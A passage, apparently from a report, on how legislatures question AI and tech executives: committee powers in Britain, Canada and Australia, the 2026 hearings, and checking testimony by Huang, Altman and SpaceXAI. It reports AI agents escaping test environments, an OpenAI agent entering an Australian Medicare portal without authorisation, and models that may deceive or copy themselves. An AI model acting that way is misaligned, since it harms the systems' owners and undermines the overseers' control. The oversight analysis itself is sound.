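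Congress can do something similar. House rules let a committee question a witness for more than five minutes per member, up to an hour in all, with equal time for each party. The committee can also let its staff ask the questions, within the same limit. Senators tried a version of this in 2018, when Republicans on the Judiciary Committee hired a prosecutor, Rachel Mitchell, to question Christine Blasey Ford about her allegation against the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh. But Mitchell had to work in five-minute instalments, with Democratic senators speaking in between, so she lacked the unbroken time a specialist needs to build one answer on another. She told Ford that no study recommended interviewing trauma victims this way.

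The main objection to pooling questioning time is that members who give up theirs get no clip to show voters. A party could compromise by giving the first half-hour to one well-prepared questioner, then letting everyone else have a turn.

**Members should ask for a yes or no when the question has one.** "Has your company ever released a model against the advice of its own safety team?" is suitable if the member explains what counts as advice. "Is your model safe?" does not have a yes-or-no answer, because a sensible witness would have to ask "safe for what?" If members insist on one word, the witness looks evasive and nobody learns anything. Witnesses should be free to explain an answer once they have given it.

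**Written follow-up.** Whenever a witness says "I don't know" or "I don't have that with me", the chair should state on the record that the question will be sent by letter, and by what date. This was needed for Cahill's missing framework and the four silences on insurance. A letter also lets someone else at the company who knows the answer supply it. The committee should publish any unanswered questions with the replies.

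### Rewriting a question

Menin's question about the kill switch shows how a vague question can become a checkable one.

1. **Start from something that happened.** "How would a kill switch work?" becomes "Has your company ever had to shut down its agents during a test?" The witness now has to describe an event.

2. **Define the term.** A kill switch could mean stopping one task, cutting a test off from the internet, or withdrawing a model from every customer. The council wanted to know whether people can regain control, so the question might say "stop every agent involved".

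3. **Name the occasion.** The question can refer to the security alerts of 27 June and 5 July 2026 that Greg Casar mentioned in his letters.

4. **Ask for something with a unit.** "Was it effective?" asks for a judgement. The time of the alert and the time when the last agent stopped are both facts, and the gap between them shows how well the shutdown worked.

5. **Check that the question is not now too narrow.** A company could answer accurately about two alerts and leave out a third. The question should therefore also cover other alerts from the same period.

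6. **Ask for the record behind the answer, and set a date.** Here that means the log entries, with any details that would help an attacker going to the committee in private.

The result might read: "OpenAI's security systems raised alerts about its agents on 27 June and 5 July 2026. For each of these alerts, and any other about its agents between 1 May and 21 July, at what time did the alert go off, and at what time had staff stopped every agent involved? Please send the log entries by 28 September."

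A request for a list of alerts belongs in a letter sent two or three weeks before the hearing. At the hearing, the member need only ask the witness under oath, "Is the list of alerts your company sent us complete?" If the witness says yes, an engineer's account or a log could show that the answer was false. If the witness does not know, the member can ask who does, and the committee can invite that person next.

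## Parliaments outside the United States

Eight days after the New York hearing, four frontier AI developers gave evidence to a committee of the British House of Commons at its invitation. There is no sign that the committee threatened anyone with a summons, and it could have done very little if the companies' American chief executives had refused one. The parliaments of Britain, Canada and Australia have long had broad powers to call witnesses, but a summons has little force abroad, where most of the people who run these companies live.

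### What a British select committee can do

The House of Commons gives its departmental select committees the power to send for "persons, papers and records". Joint committees of the Commons and the House of Lords can have similar powers. One such committee can require documents and examine witnesses, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

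Committees nearly always start with an invitation. If the person declines, the committee can vote to order them to attend, and the Serjeant at Arms, the official who keeps order in the Commons, has the summons delivered. This usually works on people in Britain who care about their reputation. Rupert and James Murdoch turned down the date MPs offered them in July 2011, at the height of the phone-hacking scandal at their newspaper the *News of the World*, but came after the committee summoned them. Mike Ashley, the founder of the retailer Sports Direct, resisted the business committee for months in 2016 before giving evidence.

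A committee cannot punish a witness who still refuses. It can only report the refusal to the whole House, which normally asks its Committee of Privileges to investigate and then votes on whether the person is in contempt. In theory the House can fine or imprison people, but it last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880, and lawyers doubt that it could do either today. In practice it passes a resolution of disapproval. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to give evidence to an inquiry into disinformation. The House formally admonished him in April 2019, and he became the prime minister's chief adviser less than four months later.

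Committees cannot order members of either House to attend. Demis Hassabis, in London, is the only head of a leading AI developer they can easily summon.

### Oaths, protection and misleading evidence

An Act of 1871 lets any Commons committee put a witness under oath. A witness who then lies commits perjury, which carries a maximum sentence of seven years. Committees seldom use the power. The Public Accounts Committee used it in 2011 to swear in the tax authority's top lawyer. In February 2024 the business committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, took sworn evidence from Post Office executives and officials who disagreed about compensation for sub-postmasters whom the Post Office had wrongly accused of theft.

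An unsworn witness who deliberately misleads a committee is in contempt of the House of Commons. In 2012 the Culture, Media and Sport Committee accused former *News of the World* executives of misleading it about how much they knew of phone hacking at the paper. In September 2016 the Committee of Privileges found against the paper's last editor, Colin Myler, and its former legal manager, Tom Crone. The House admonished both men the following month, a slight penalty that came four years after the accusation.

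Witnesses in Britain have strong legal protection. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights of 1689 bars courts from questioning what someone says in proceedings in Parliament, so nobody can sue a witness for libel or for breaking a confidentiality agreement over evidence given to a committee. An Act of 1892 also makes it a crime to punish someone for having given evidence. These protections matter for former employees of AI companies, some of whom have signed contracts that limit what they can say about those companies.

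The same protection covers the companies. A plaintiff in an English court generally cannot use an executive's answers to MPs to show that the company was at fault, whereas American plaintiffs can quote what an executive tells Congress. A lawyer would therefore have less reason to advise a chief executive against testifying to Parliament than to Congress, though American courts might not apply the British rule.

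Canada and Australia inherited the British system and have changed parts of it.

| Parliament | Oath | Penalty for defying a summons | Penalty for false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK House of Commons | Available, rarely used | Contempt; in practice an admonishment | Perjury if sworn; contempt if not |
| Canadian House of Commons | Available at the committee's choice | Contempt, decided by the whole House | Perjury if sworn; contempt if not |
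| Australian Parliament | Available, often not required | Contempt: up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company | Contempt, sworn or not |

Canada's MPs used their power in April 2024, when they called Kristian Firth, a government contractor who had refused to answer a committee's questions, to the bar of the House to be reprimanded. He was the first private citizen to undergo this in more than a century. Australia is the only one of the three to have set its maximum penalties in a modern statute, passed in 1987. The maximum fine for a company would be negligible for any frontier AI developer.

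### Attempts to strengthen the powers

British MPs have argued for decades about what to do with select committees' power to summon witnesses, which is widely known to be mostly unenforceable. In 2013 a joint committee preferred that Parliament restate its existing powers before trying to legislate. The Commons admonished Myler and Crone in 2016 and, on the same day, asked the Committee of Privileges to consider how select committees could enforce their summonses.

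A 2021 draft bill would make it a crime to disobey a summons without a reasonable excuse, with a maximum sentence of two years. The committee confirmed the proposal in 2022 after consulting on it.

The main argument for the bill is that a refusal would go to a court, which can hear both sides and impose a penalty that people take seriously. Opponents worry that judges would have to decide whether a committee's demand was proper, when Parliament has spent more than three centuries keeping the courts out of its business. MPs can also be rude and partisan questioners, and some people think witnesses should have better safeguards before refusing to face them becomes a crime. Parliament does not appear to have passed such a law.

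A new offence would have helped with Cummings, but it would have little effect on an American chief executive who stays in the United States, because Britain would have to extradite him for declining to attend a hearing. Mark Zuckerberg's case best shows how much this matters.

### Zuckerberg's refusals, 2018 and 2019

In March 2018 newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Damian Collins, who chaired the Commons committee investigating disinformation, asked Zuckerberg to give evidence. Facebook offered a choice of two senior executives instead, and the committee chose the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer. It questioned him for more than four hours in April and complained afterwards that he had failed to fully answer about 40 questions. Collins then said the committee would summon Zuckerberg the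 next time he entered the country, but Zuckerberg did not come.

Mark Zuckerberg testified in Washington in April 2018, and in May he met leaders of the European Parliament in Brussels. They asked all their questions first, and he used the remaining time to answer the ones he chose. Several of the leaders were furious, and Facebook later sent written answers. The European Parliament cannot compel private witnesses, but it can withdraw lobbyists' entry passes, as it did with Amazon's in 2024 after the company declined to attend hearings. Losing those passes might hurt an AI developer with a large lobbying office in Brussels more than an Australian fine would.

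Collins next tried to add pressure by involving legislators from other countries. On 27 November 2018 legislators from nine countries, including Canada, France, Brazil and Singapore, sat together in London as an "International Grand Committee". They had asked Zuckerberg to appear, and put out a chair and a nameplate for him. Facebook instead sent Richard Allan, its vice-president for policy solutions, who conceded that his chief executive's absence did not look great.

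Days earlier, Collins had learned that Ted Kramer, an American software developer who was suing Facebook in California, was in London on business with a cache of Facebook's internal emails that a Californian court had sealed. The Serjeant at Arms sent an officer to his hotel, and Kramer handed the papers over after MPs warned him that he could face a fine or prison. The committee published about 250 pages of them in December. It had obtained Zuckerberg's emails, although he never appeared before it. A committee investigating an AI developer could likewise seek documents from contractors, former staff or opponents in litigation who are in the country.

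In May 2019 Canada's parliamentary ethics committee, which was due to host the next meeting of the international group, summoned Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, to Ottawa. Facebook sent two policy officials, Kevin Chan and Neil Potts, instead. The committee responded with an open-ended summons that would take effect if either executive entered Canada, but neither has testified as a result.

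In its final report, in February 2019, Collins's committee accused Zuckerberg of showing contempt towards Parliament. He suffered no penalty, and it is hard to identify any business that Facebook lost as a result, but his refusals became part of the case for regulating social media in Britain. By this precedent, the chief executive of an AI developer in 2026 can safely refuse to testify, but a company that sends nobody lets its critics draw attention to its absence with photographs of an empty chair.

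### The Commons session of 13 October 2026

On 22 September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Infobae, the letters contained ten questions on subjects such as compulsory safety tests and whether the directors who approve a model's release should be personally liable. The companies had a week to confirm that they would appear. LBC reported that the committee also asked for written answers beforehand. UK Parliament published sample questions, including whether firms would accept a duty to report serious incidents, such as a model deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

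The government had not yet decided on a policy. The day after the invitations went out, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to Byrne that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

All four companies accepted and sent policy staff. The timetable in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three one-hour panels.

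- **2 p.m., researchers and former employees:** Daniel Kokotajlo, who had testified in Washington and New York within the previous fortnight; Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher; Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI; and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute.
- **3 p.m., the companies:** Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta.
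- **4 p.m., officials:** Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, and two senior civil servants.

Booth-Smith was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street and now sits in the House of Lords, so the committee could not have summoned him personally. The same was true of Allan, also a peer, in 2018. In February, Sherman had already told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain's approach to AI was "really thoughtful and sensible", Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported.

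The order of the panels let MPs put the former employees' evidence to the companies straight away. The companies then disagreed in public about the main question, whether the law should bind them. Booth-Smith said that rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon, who was more cautious, wanted some elements to be compulsory, starting with incident reports, and supported an international convention. He thought that relying entirely on voluntary commitments was not a good long-term plan for the most advanced models.

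When an MP asked Larter whether he supported a binding legal framework, he replied that Google DeepMind's priority was to work on standards. Sherman was glad that Britain already had regulators for particular industries to build on. Neither man endorsed legislation or rejected it outright. Infobae reported that Byrne told Wired he had wanted to expose these differences and to show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. He evidently held that view of self-regulation before the session, though two of the four companies largely agreed with him.

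OpenAI gave the most specific evidence. Duff Gordon said the company had scrapped the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because "it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered this as proof that OpenAI took safety seriously, but a sceptic could equally take it as proof that OpenAI had trained a model it could not safely release, and that only OpenAI had been in a position to stop the release. Because he named the model and gave a reason, an investigator could compare his account with the company's test results.

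Booth-Smith said of Anthropic's released models that "we think they are safe". He said the most immediate risk was in cybersecurity, where the company's Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month. He added that AI could do real harm by helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, was giving the same warning at the same time in his annual threat speech.

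MPs also asked whether a company would withdraw a model if the AI Security Institute or an intelligence agency warned that it was dangerous. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would take the model off the market if an agency presented convincing evidence, as TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would check the warning at once and *could* halt training or deployment if it controlled the model. Both pointed out that their companies do not always control a model when another company hosts it.

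These commitments are firmer than anything the four witnesses gave the New York council, but the company decides whether the evidence is convincing, and it makes no promise about models running on other firms' computers. MPs could usefully have asked each company which of its models other firms hosted, and whether the contracts let it switch them off.

On the last panel, Cat Little, the top official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now. De Zoete said his institute does not certify, approve or reject models.

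### From the session to the report

The next day the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) quotes Byrne accusing the companies of "disarray" over the rules. Five weeks after the session, on 18 November, the committee published its conclusions in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), HC 689. The report describes ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI and calls for a bill in the next parliamentary session. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service.

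The companies' evidence is much more relevant to some of these gaps than to others. The table lists six of the gaps alongside what witnesses told the committee.

| Gap | Evidence | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| No legal right of access to models | The AI Security Institute tests only what companies hand over | Officials |
| No independent check on safety claims | Companies would not release unsafe models, but they judge this themselves | Developers |
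| No duty to report incidents | This should be among the first things to become compulsory | OpenAI |
| No power to stop a release | The institute cannot block a model | Officials |
| Weak safeguards when a release cannot be reversed | Developers do not always control models that others host | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Contracts and money discourage staff from speaking out | Former employees |

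The committee used the developers' assurances mainly as evidence of a problem. According to a summary of the findings by SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the companies set different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them. The committee could reasonably use the testimony this way without deciding whether the assurances were true, because the problem was that nobody outside the companies could check them.

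The evidence on irreversible release matches the committee's concern less closely. Booth-Smith and Duff Gordon were talking about models on other companies' servers, which a contract could in principle cover. The committee was more worried about models that anyone can download and copy, which cannot be recalled. The companies' reported testimony contains little that MPs could have used to fill other gaps, such as how to define an unacceptable harm or who should pay for one.

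The report also refers to agents that had escaped their test environments and entered government systems. The companies and the press had already made those incidents public, so MPs were unlikely to learn much more from a hearing with policy executives.

### Australia asks for Altman and Amodei

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed this in late September, and a Senate inquiry led by the Greens then wrote to Altman and Amodei asking them to appear in Canberra on 1 October. The inquiry was about how AI and data centres affect communities, water and energy, but its chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, argued that the companies could not deal with the breach entirely in private.

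Neither of the men invited from Anthropic and OpenAI attended the Australian Senate's AI hearing on 1 October. Both companies said the invitation had arrived only late the week before (The Straits Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1*, 2026). Anthropic asked for another date. OpenAI said it would stay in touch about further hearings and that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, would fly to Sydney for a different committee on 6 October.

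As Stan (2026) pointed out in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*, that joint committee, which had a Labor chair, had not asked for either chief executive. OpenAI had already sent it a written submission, and the committee was due to report by the end of November. The short notice is a fair reason for missing 1 October, but it does not explain why OpenAI offered Kwon to one committee and only future contact to the other. The company may have preferred the inquiry with more influence over legislation. It may also have expected a kinder reception from a committee chaired by a member of the governing party, which wants American AI investment.

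Jo Briskey, the chair of the Australian inquiry, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and Kwon began with an apology. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learned of the breach in August while reviewing earlier training runs. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in, in an email to a publicly listed address.

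Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but now accepted that it should share even partial information immediately. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reported that, when asked why nobody had contacted a minister, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that he also agreed the government might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. That admission was damaging because it suggests Australia's own security was inadequate.

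The committee can check some of his other answers later. He said OpenAI had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public, that it was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, and that it had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. The state government can confirm or contradict the last claim from its own records.

Anthropic sent Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, and Jeffrey Bleich, its special envoy and a former US ambassador to Australia. Orr told the committee that Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case of its models entering Australian government systems without authorisation. His answer was careful and probably sincere, but it is only as reliable as the search, and Anthropic had taken about three months to notice the first of its own incidents earlier in the year.

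AI companies were less forthcoming with a 2024 Australian Senate inquiry into AI. Its final report criticised their "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. The inquiry's chair, Tony Sheldon, compared the evidence of Amazon, Google and Meta to "a cheap magic trick", according to ScreenHub's *'Unprecedented theft'*. Meta's privacy director at first denied that the company had used Australians' posts since 2007 to train its AI. She then agreed when Senator David Shoebridge put it to her that Meta had taken every public post unless the user had made it private.

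Six days after Kwon appeared before the 2026 committee, Briskey and her Liberal deputy wrote to Albanese recommending independent safety audits and clear deadlines for reporting incidents, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Both companies had already said they would welcome compulsory reporting. The committee's final report made 46 recommendations. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that one would stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of its compulsory disclosures about unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently. The aim is to remove a reason for companies to keep quiet, and this would probably encourage more candour than an oath would.

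### What the lack of an oath cost the Commons

No published account of the 13 October session mentions an oath. The lack of one probably made little difference, because the companies mostly gave opinions about what the law should be or said they believed their models were safe.

The comparison with New York supports this. OpenAI's witness there said under oath that the company had delayed releases, but news coverage reported no model or date. In London, its witness, apparently unsworn, named GPT-6.1 Astra and explained what was wrong with it. The London answer was more useful, though the difference may come from the question, the witness, or OpenAI having a recent decision it was proud of.

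An oath would have made a false account of GPT-6.1 Astra a crime instead of a contempt of Parliament, but prosecutions for lying to a select committee are practically unknown. MPs could have checked the account more quickly by asking De Zoete, who gave evidence after the companies, whether his institute had tested the model and what it had found.

The case for sworn testimony was strongest for the first two panels. Former employees described commercial pressure and a poor safety culture, while the companies described rigorous processes. Where they disagreed about events, such as whether a manager overruled a safety team, sworn evidence from both sides would have given the committee a firmer basis for judging what happened. It had taken sworn evidence about the Post Office in 2024, when witnesses contradicted each other about particular conversations. But the AI companies' policy chiefs were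 unlikely to have been present when a manager made such a decision.

The time limit and the choice of witnesses limited what the committee could learn more than the lack of an oath did. Four companies shared an hour, which left each about 15 minutes, and none of the witnesses ran safety tests. Hassabis, who is based in London, could have attended. The committee has said that its inquiry will stay open and that it will return to unanswered questions. If it takes up a particular incident, it should ask for the engineers who handled it and question them under oath.

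## Checking the testimony and what has come of it

Prosecutors almost never charge anyone with lying to a legislature, so checking whether testimony is true falls to committee staff, journalists, and opponents in court. They can compare an answer with documents, other witnesses' testimony, the findings of outside investigators, and what the company does later.

### What to compare an answer with

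Documents are usually the best test of testimony, because people wrote them before they knew what a committee would ask. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, used Nvidia's documents this way. Nvidia had described its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, as a way to promote the AI "ecosystem" and improve its products. According to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026), the documents showed that Nvidia had given technical support for a model that China's military used in its systems. Both accounts could be true, since engineers often improve a product by helping a customer, but Nvidia's left out what the committee most wanted to know.

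This only works if the documents still exist. KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026) reported that Huang told House members he routinely deleted his messages and couldn't recall whether he had deleted those with President Trump. Two days later, Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, "no matter how tangential" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A committee investigating an AI developer should make that demand in its first letter, before the company's systems overwrite any logs.

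Other witnesses can supply information missing from the papers, though they often have something at stake themselves. Outside investigators such as METR have less at stake, but the company decides what they see.

Checking testimony against a company's later conduct takes the longest. Altman's 2023 answer to Hawley about advertising appears to have been true when he gave it, but OpenAI changed its position and began testing advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026.

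A mismatch of this sort may be a contradiction, an omission or the result of a change in circumstances, though critics tend to call any of them a lie. Two statements contradict each other only if they can't both be true of the same thing at the same time. A witness who tells the truth but leaves out something important has made an omission, which a better question might have prevented. To tell which has happened, a checker needs the exact words of the question and answer, and the date on which the witness learned each fact.

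### Huang, his general counsel and the transcript

The House committees published the transcript of Huang's closed interview on 4 December 2026, three days after the interview. By their count he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times in nearly 300 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it "willful blindness". The total is weaker evidence than it seems, because an answer about an acquaintance's husband counts as much as one about Nvidia's own sales.

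Much of the questioning was about Alice Huang, with whom Huang had had a relationship. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, which it denies.

The transcript also let outsiders check what the lawmakers had said about the interview. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s top lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang* reported that Huang had admitted on 1 December that some chips had been smuggled, and that Alice Huang had had unmonitored access to his devices. The Los Angeles Times quoted a vaguer answer on smuggling from the transcript, in which Huang said "I've seen reports" and that he understood Nvidia's legal and finance staff looked into such things. On the devices, KPBS reported, he first said "I do not believe so". When asked whether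 he had ever fallen asleep in a room with her while his devices were there, he said he believed it had happened in Shanghai in 2024. Lawmakers could reasonably infer that she could have accessed his devices, but he hadn't said so himself.

The more important question was what Huang had known about Megaspeed, and when. The dates below come mainly from WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) and Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

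| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| "Sometime in 2024" | Huang learns that the US government is investigating Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, puts Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list |
| November 2025 | Huang tells Bloomberg that Nvidia has found "no diversion" of its chips to China |
| 1 December 2026 | He tells House members that he learned of the listing only afterwards and doesn't know the reason for it |
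| 3 December 2026 | He tells senators that Megaspeed had not seemed to want Nvidia to "look at all the boxes", and that he believes chips are being smuggled to China |

Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed five months before Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion of chips. Elizabeth Warren reminded him that he was under oath and accused him of lying to the public and investors. He replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips. When she pressed him on whether his earlier statements were true, he said, "I made statements that were truthful."

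His defence holds if "no diversion" meant that Nvidia had found none at Megaspeed. It is much weaker if he meant Nvidia's chips in general, since, as Warren pointed out, newspapers had already reported smuggling on their front pages. He may also have learned more in the year between the interview and the hearing, which would explain a change in his view. It is still unclear when he heard about the no-sell list. He told senators it was "sometime later" and that he could not recall when. An email from Teter's office might show the date.

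On Tuesday Huang did not know why Teter had listed Megaspeed. On Thursday he gave the reason, as Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports, and told senators that he had learned the details only that week. That is plausible, since his lawyers had two days to prepare him for the same question.

Teter gave his account to House members on the day in between. Unlike Huang's, it is known mainly from what lawmakers told reporters. Mast said that some of it "absolutely" contradicted Huang, but his explanation was a complaint about ignorance, that Huang had said "I don't know" or "I don't recall" where a chief executive should have had an answer. To show that an "I don't know" was false, the committee would need evidence of what Huang knew, and Teter's better memory is not evidence of that. Asked whether Teter had contradicted Huang, Moolenaar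 said "Yes", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang's testimony in widening inquiry*. But his written statement complained that Teter's testimony had "many of the same deficiencies".

Teter added that Alice Huang had asked Huang for a job in government relations for Nvidia in China. He said Huang had told him about the request while travelling there with Trump's delegation, and that she did not get the job. Gregory Meeks, the ranking member on Foreign Affairs, found it "incredible" that Huang had not mentioned this the day before. It was an omission rather than a false answer, unless someone had asked Huang whether she had ever wanted anything from Nvidia. The denials that KPBS reported were about other things, such as whether she had lobbied him on export controls. Nvidia declined to comment.

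Huang and Teter came closest to contradicting each other over who ran compliance with export law. Huang reportedly said that Teter was "really in charge" of it. According to Engadget's *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony*, Meeks said that, by Teter's account, nobody really was. Even these two accounts are consistent if colleagues assumed that compliance was the general counsel's job and he had no dedicated officer to do the work. Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer post.

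Teter is well informed but hardly neutral. He had put Megaspeed on the list, contacted the Commerce Department about it and confronted Huang over the affair, so an account in which he acted and his chief executive knew little reflects well on him. Meeks also said the White House had told Teter to be "thoughtful" in his testimony, which Meeks took as an attempt to influence it. Readers will be able to judge his testimony better if the committees publish his transcript too.

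Nobody has charged Huang or Nvidia with a crime over this. Warren said Huang should face prosecution "if it turns out" that he had committed a crime. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas about chip smuggling, but a person familiar with the matter told NPR that investigators do not regard the company as a target, KIOS reported.

### SpaceXAI's assurances and Grok

SpaceXAI's testimony to the New York City Council on 16 October 2026 was easier to test, because anyone can use its product, Grok. Its witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, presented the company as focused on safety. Speaker Menin found this hard to reconcile with the account of Devin Kim, one of the AI unit's first employees and now a whistleblower, who told the committee that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. Menin had also tried Grok, and said it produced sexualised images with her face within seconds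 and offered options to make them more sexual, EFE reported.

Menin's trial is good evidence that Grok's safeguards failed at least once. A claim to be focused on safety is too general for a single image to refute, but the image would have contradicted testimony that Grok would not make a sexualised image of a real person without consent. For others to repeat the trial, Menin's office would need to publish the date, the wording of the request and the version of Grok she used, none of which EFE's report gives.

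Menin used a picture of herself, which avoided the question of consent. She also complained about sexualised images of minors, but nobody should repeat the trial with pictures of children. To check that complaint, a committee would have to rely on the company's records, the police or child-protection groups.

Kim's evidence concerns a company policy that could have changed between his departure and the hearing. The phrase "tasteful nudes" might also have covered only invented people or consenting adults. The council could settle both points by asking the company for its current written rules and those from Kim's last month there.

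Castillo Madrid avoided discussing Kim's dismissal, which Menin called "extremely worrying". She may have had a reason, since employers often refuse to discuss individual dismissals in case they end up in court. But CBS News had reported before the hearing that council members would ask about whistleblower protections, so she could at least have come ready to explain the company's general policy. EFE reported no reply from her to Menin's test of Grok.

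The evidence supports the claim that the company's general assurances gave the council little information about what Grok would do, which is narrower than Menin's verdict on the testimony as a whole. Courts may learn more from two lawsuits reported in Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026). Baltimore sued X and xAI in March over sexualised images made without consent, and a group of teenagers has sued xAI in California. The claims in these suits are allegations, and the council's subpoena did not mean that it had found any violation.

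### Altman's "no equity"

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run an AI agency, and Altman said he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered under oath that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI", and Kennedy joked that Altman needed a lawyer. AIChief's *Sam Altman*, which reposts a TechCrunch report, recounts the exchange.

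Journalists, critics and opposing lawyers have since turned up several financial connections.

| Connection | How it bears on the 2023 answer | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| A share in a fund of Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, which holds a stake in OpenAI | Omission of an indirect interest | Altman: people understand what it means to be "a passive owner of many venture funds" |
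| A tiny share in a Sequoia fund with some exposure to OpenAI | Omission, if he knew of the exposure at the time | OpenAI: he learned of it later and has no remaining commitments to the fund |
| Legal control of the OpenAI Startup Fund, since transferred | None, since the fund invests in other companies | OpenAI: a temporary arrangement to get the fund running quickly |
| Stakes in nine companies that have done business with OpenAI, together worth more than $2 billion | None on equity in OpenAI; some of the deals came after 2023 | Altman: he recused himself from key discussions |

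Gary Marcus, a fellow witness at the 2023 hearing, raised the Y Combinator interest that December and called Altman's statement "only half the truth", in a passage quoted by Gruber (2026). All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia* gives OpenAI's reply about Sequoia, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI Startup Fund* gives its explanation of the Startup Fund. Altman confirmed the Y Combinator interest on 12 May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against him and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

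Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said Altman had not disclosed this to the Senate. Altman agreed that he hadn't mentioned it, and gave the answer about venture funds. Molo asked whether he had thought Senator Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor.

The statement about equity seems to have been literally true, because no one has shown that Altman owned shares in OpenAI directly. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* says he now appeared to have had an equity stake, but that blurs the difference between owning part of a company and owning part of a fund that invests in it. Still, the statement left out his share in the fund, which gains when OpenAI's value rises, and a senator who heard "no equity" would probably have concluded that he had no such interest. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Bronston* would make a perjury charge over a literally true answer very difficult, and no prosecutor has brought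 one.

The $2 billion figure is weaker evidence about 2023 than it first appears. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms* took it from a court document that valued Altman's holdings at the end of 2025. The largest, worth $1.7 billion, was in the fusion company Helion Energy, which signed its first agreement with OpenAI in 2024. These later dates don't fully settle the matter, because Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion. He said that his conflicts were fully disclosed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

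One more question in 2023 would have revealed most of this: "Do you hold any financial interest, directly or through a fund, in OpenAI or any company it does or may do business with?"

### The ten New York bills

When SpaceXAI testified on 16 October, the New York City Council was considering ten AI bills, CBS News reported. They included Menin's own bill on validation and shutdown, as well as measures on the privacy of chatbot data and unauthorised AI depictions of public officials. No vote on any of them had been reported by early December. Carmen de la Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, promised at the October hearing to keep pushing legislation.

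Two months is a short time for a bill that would affect some of the world's largest companies. The council is also anxious not to drive those companies away. Menin told Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, that the council was not "in any way looking to stifle innovation".

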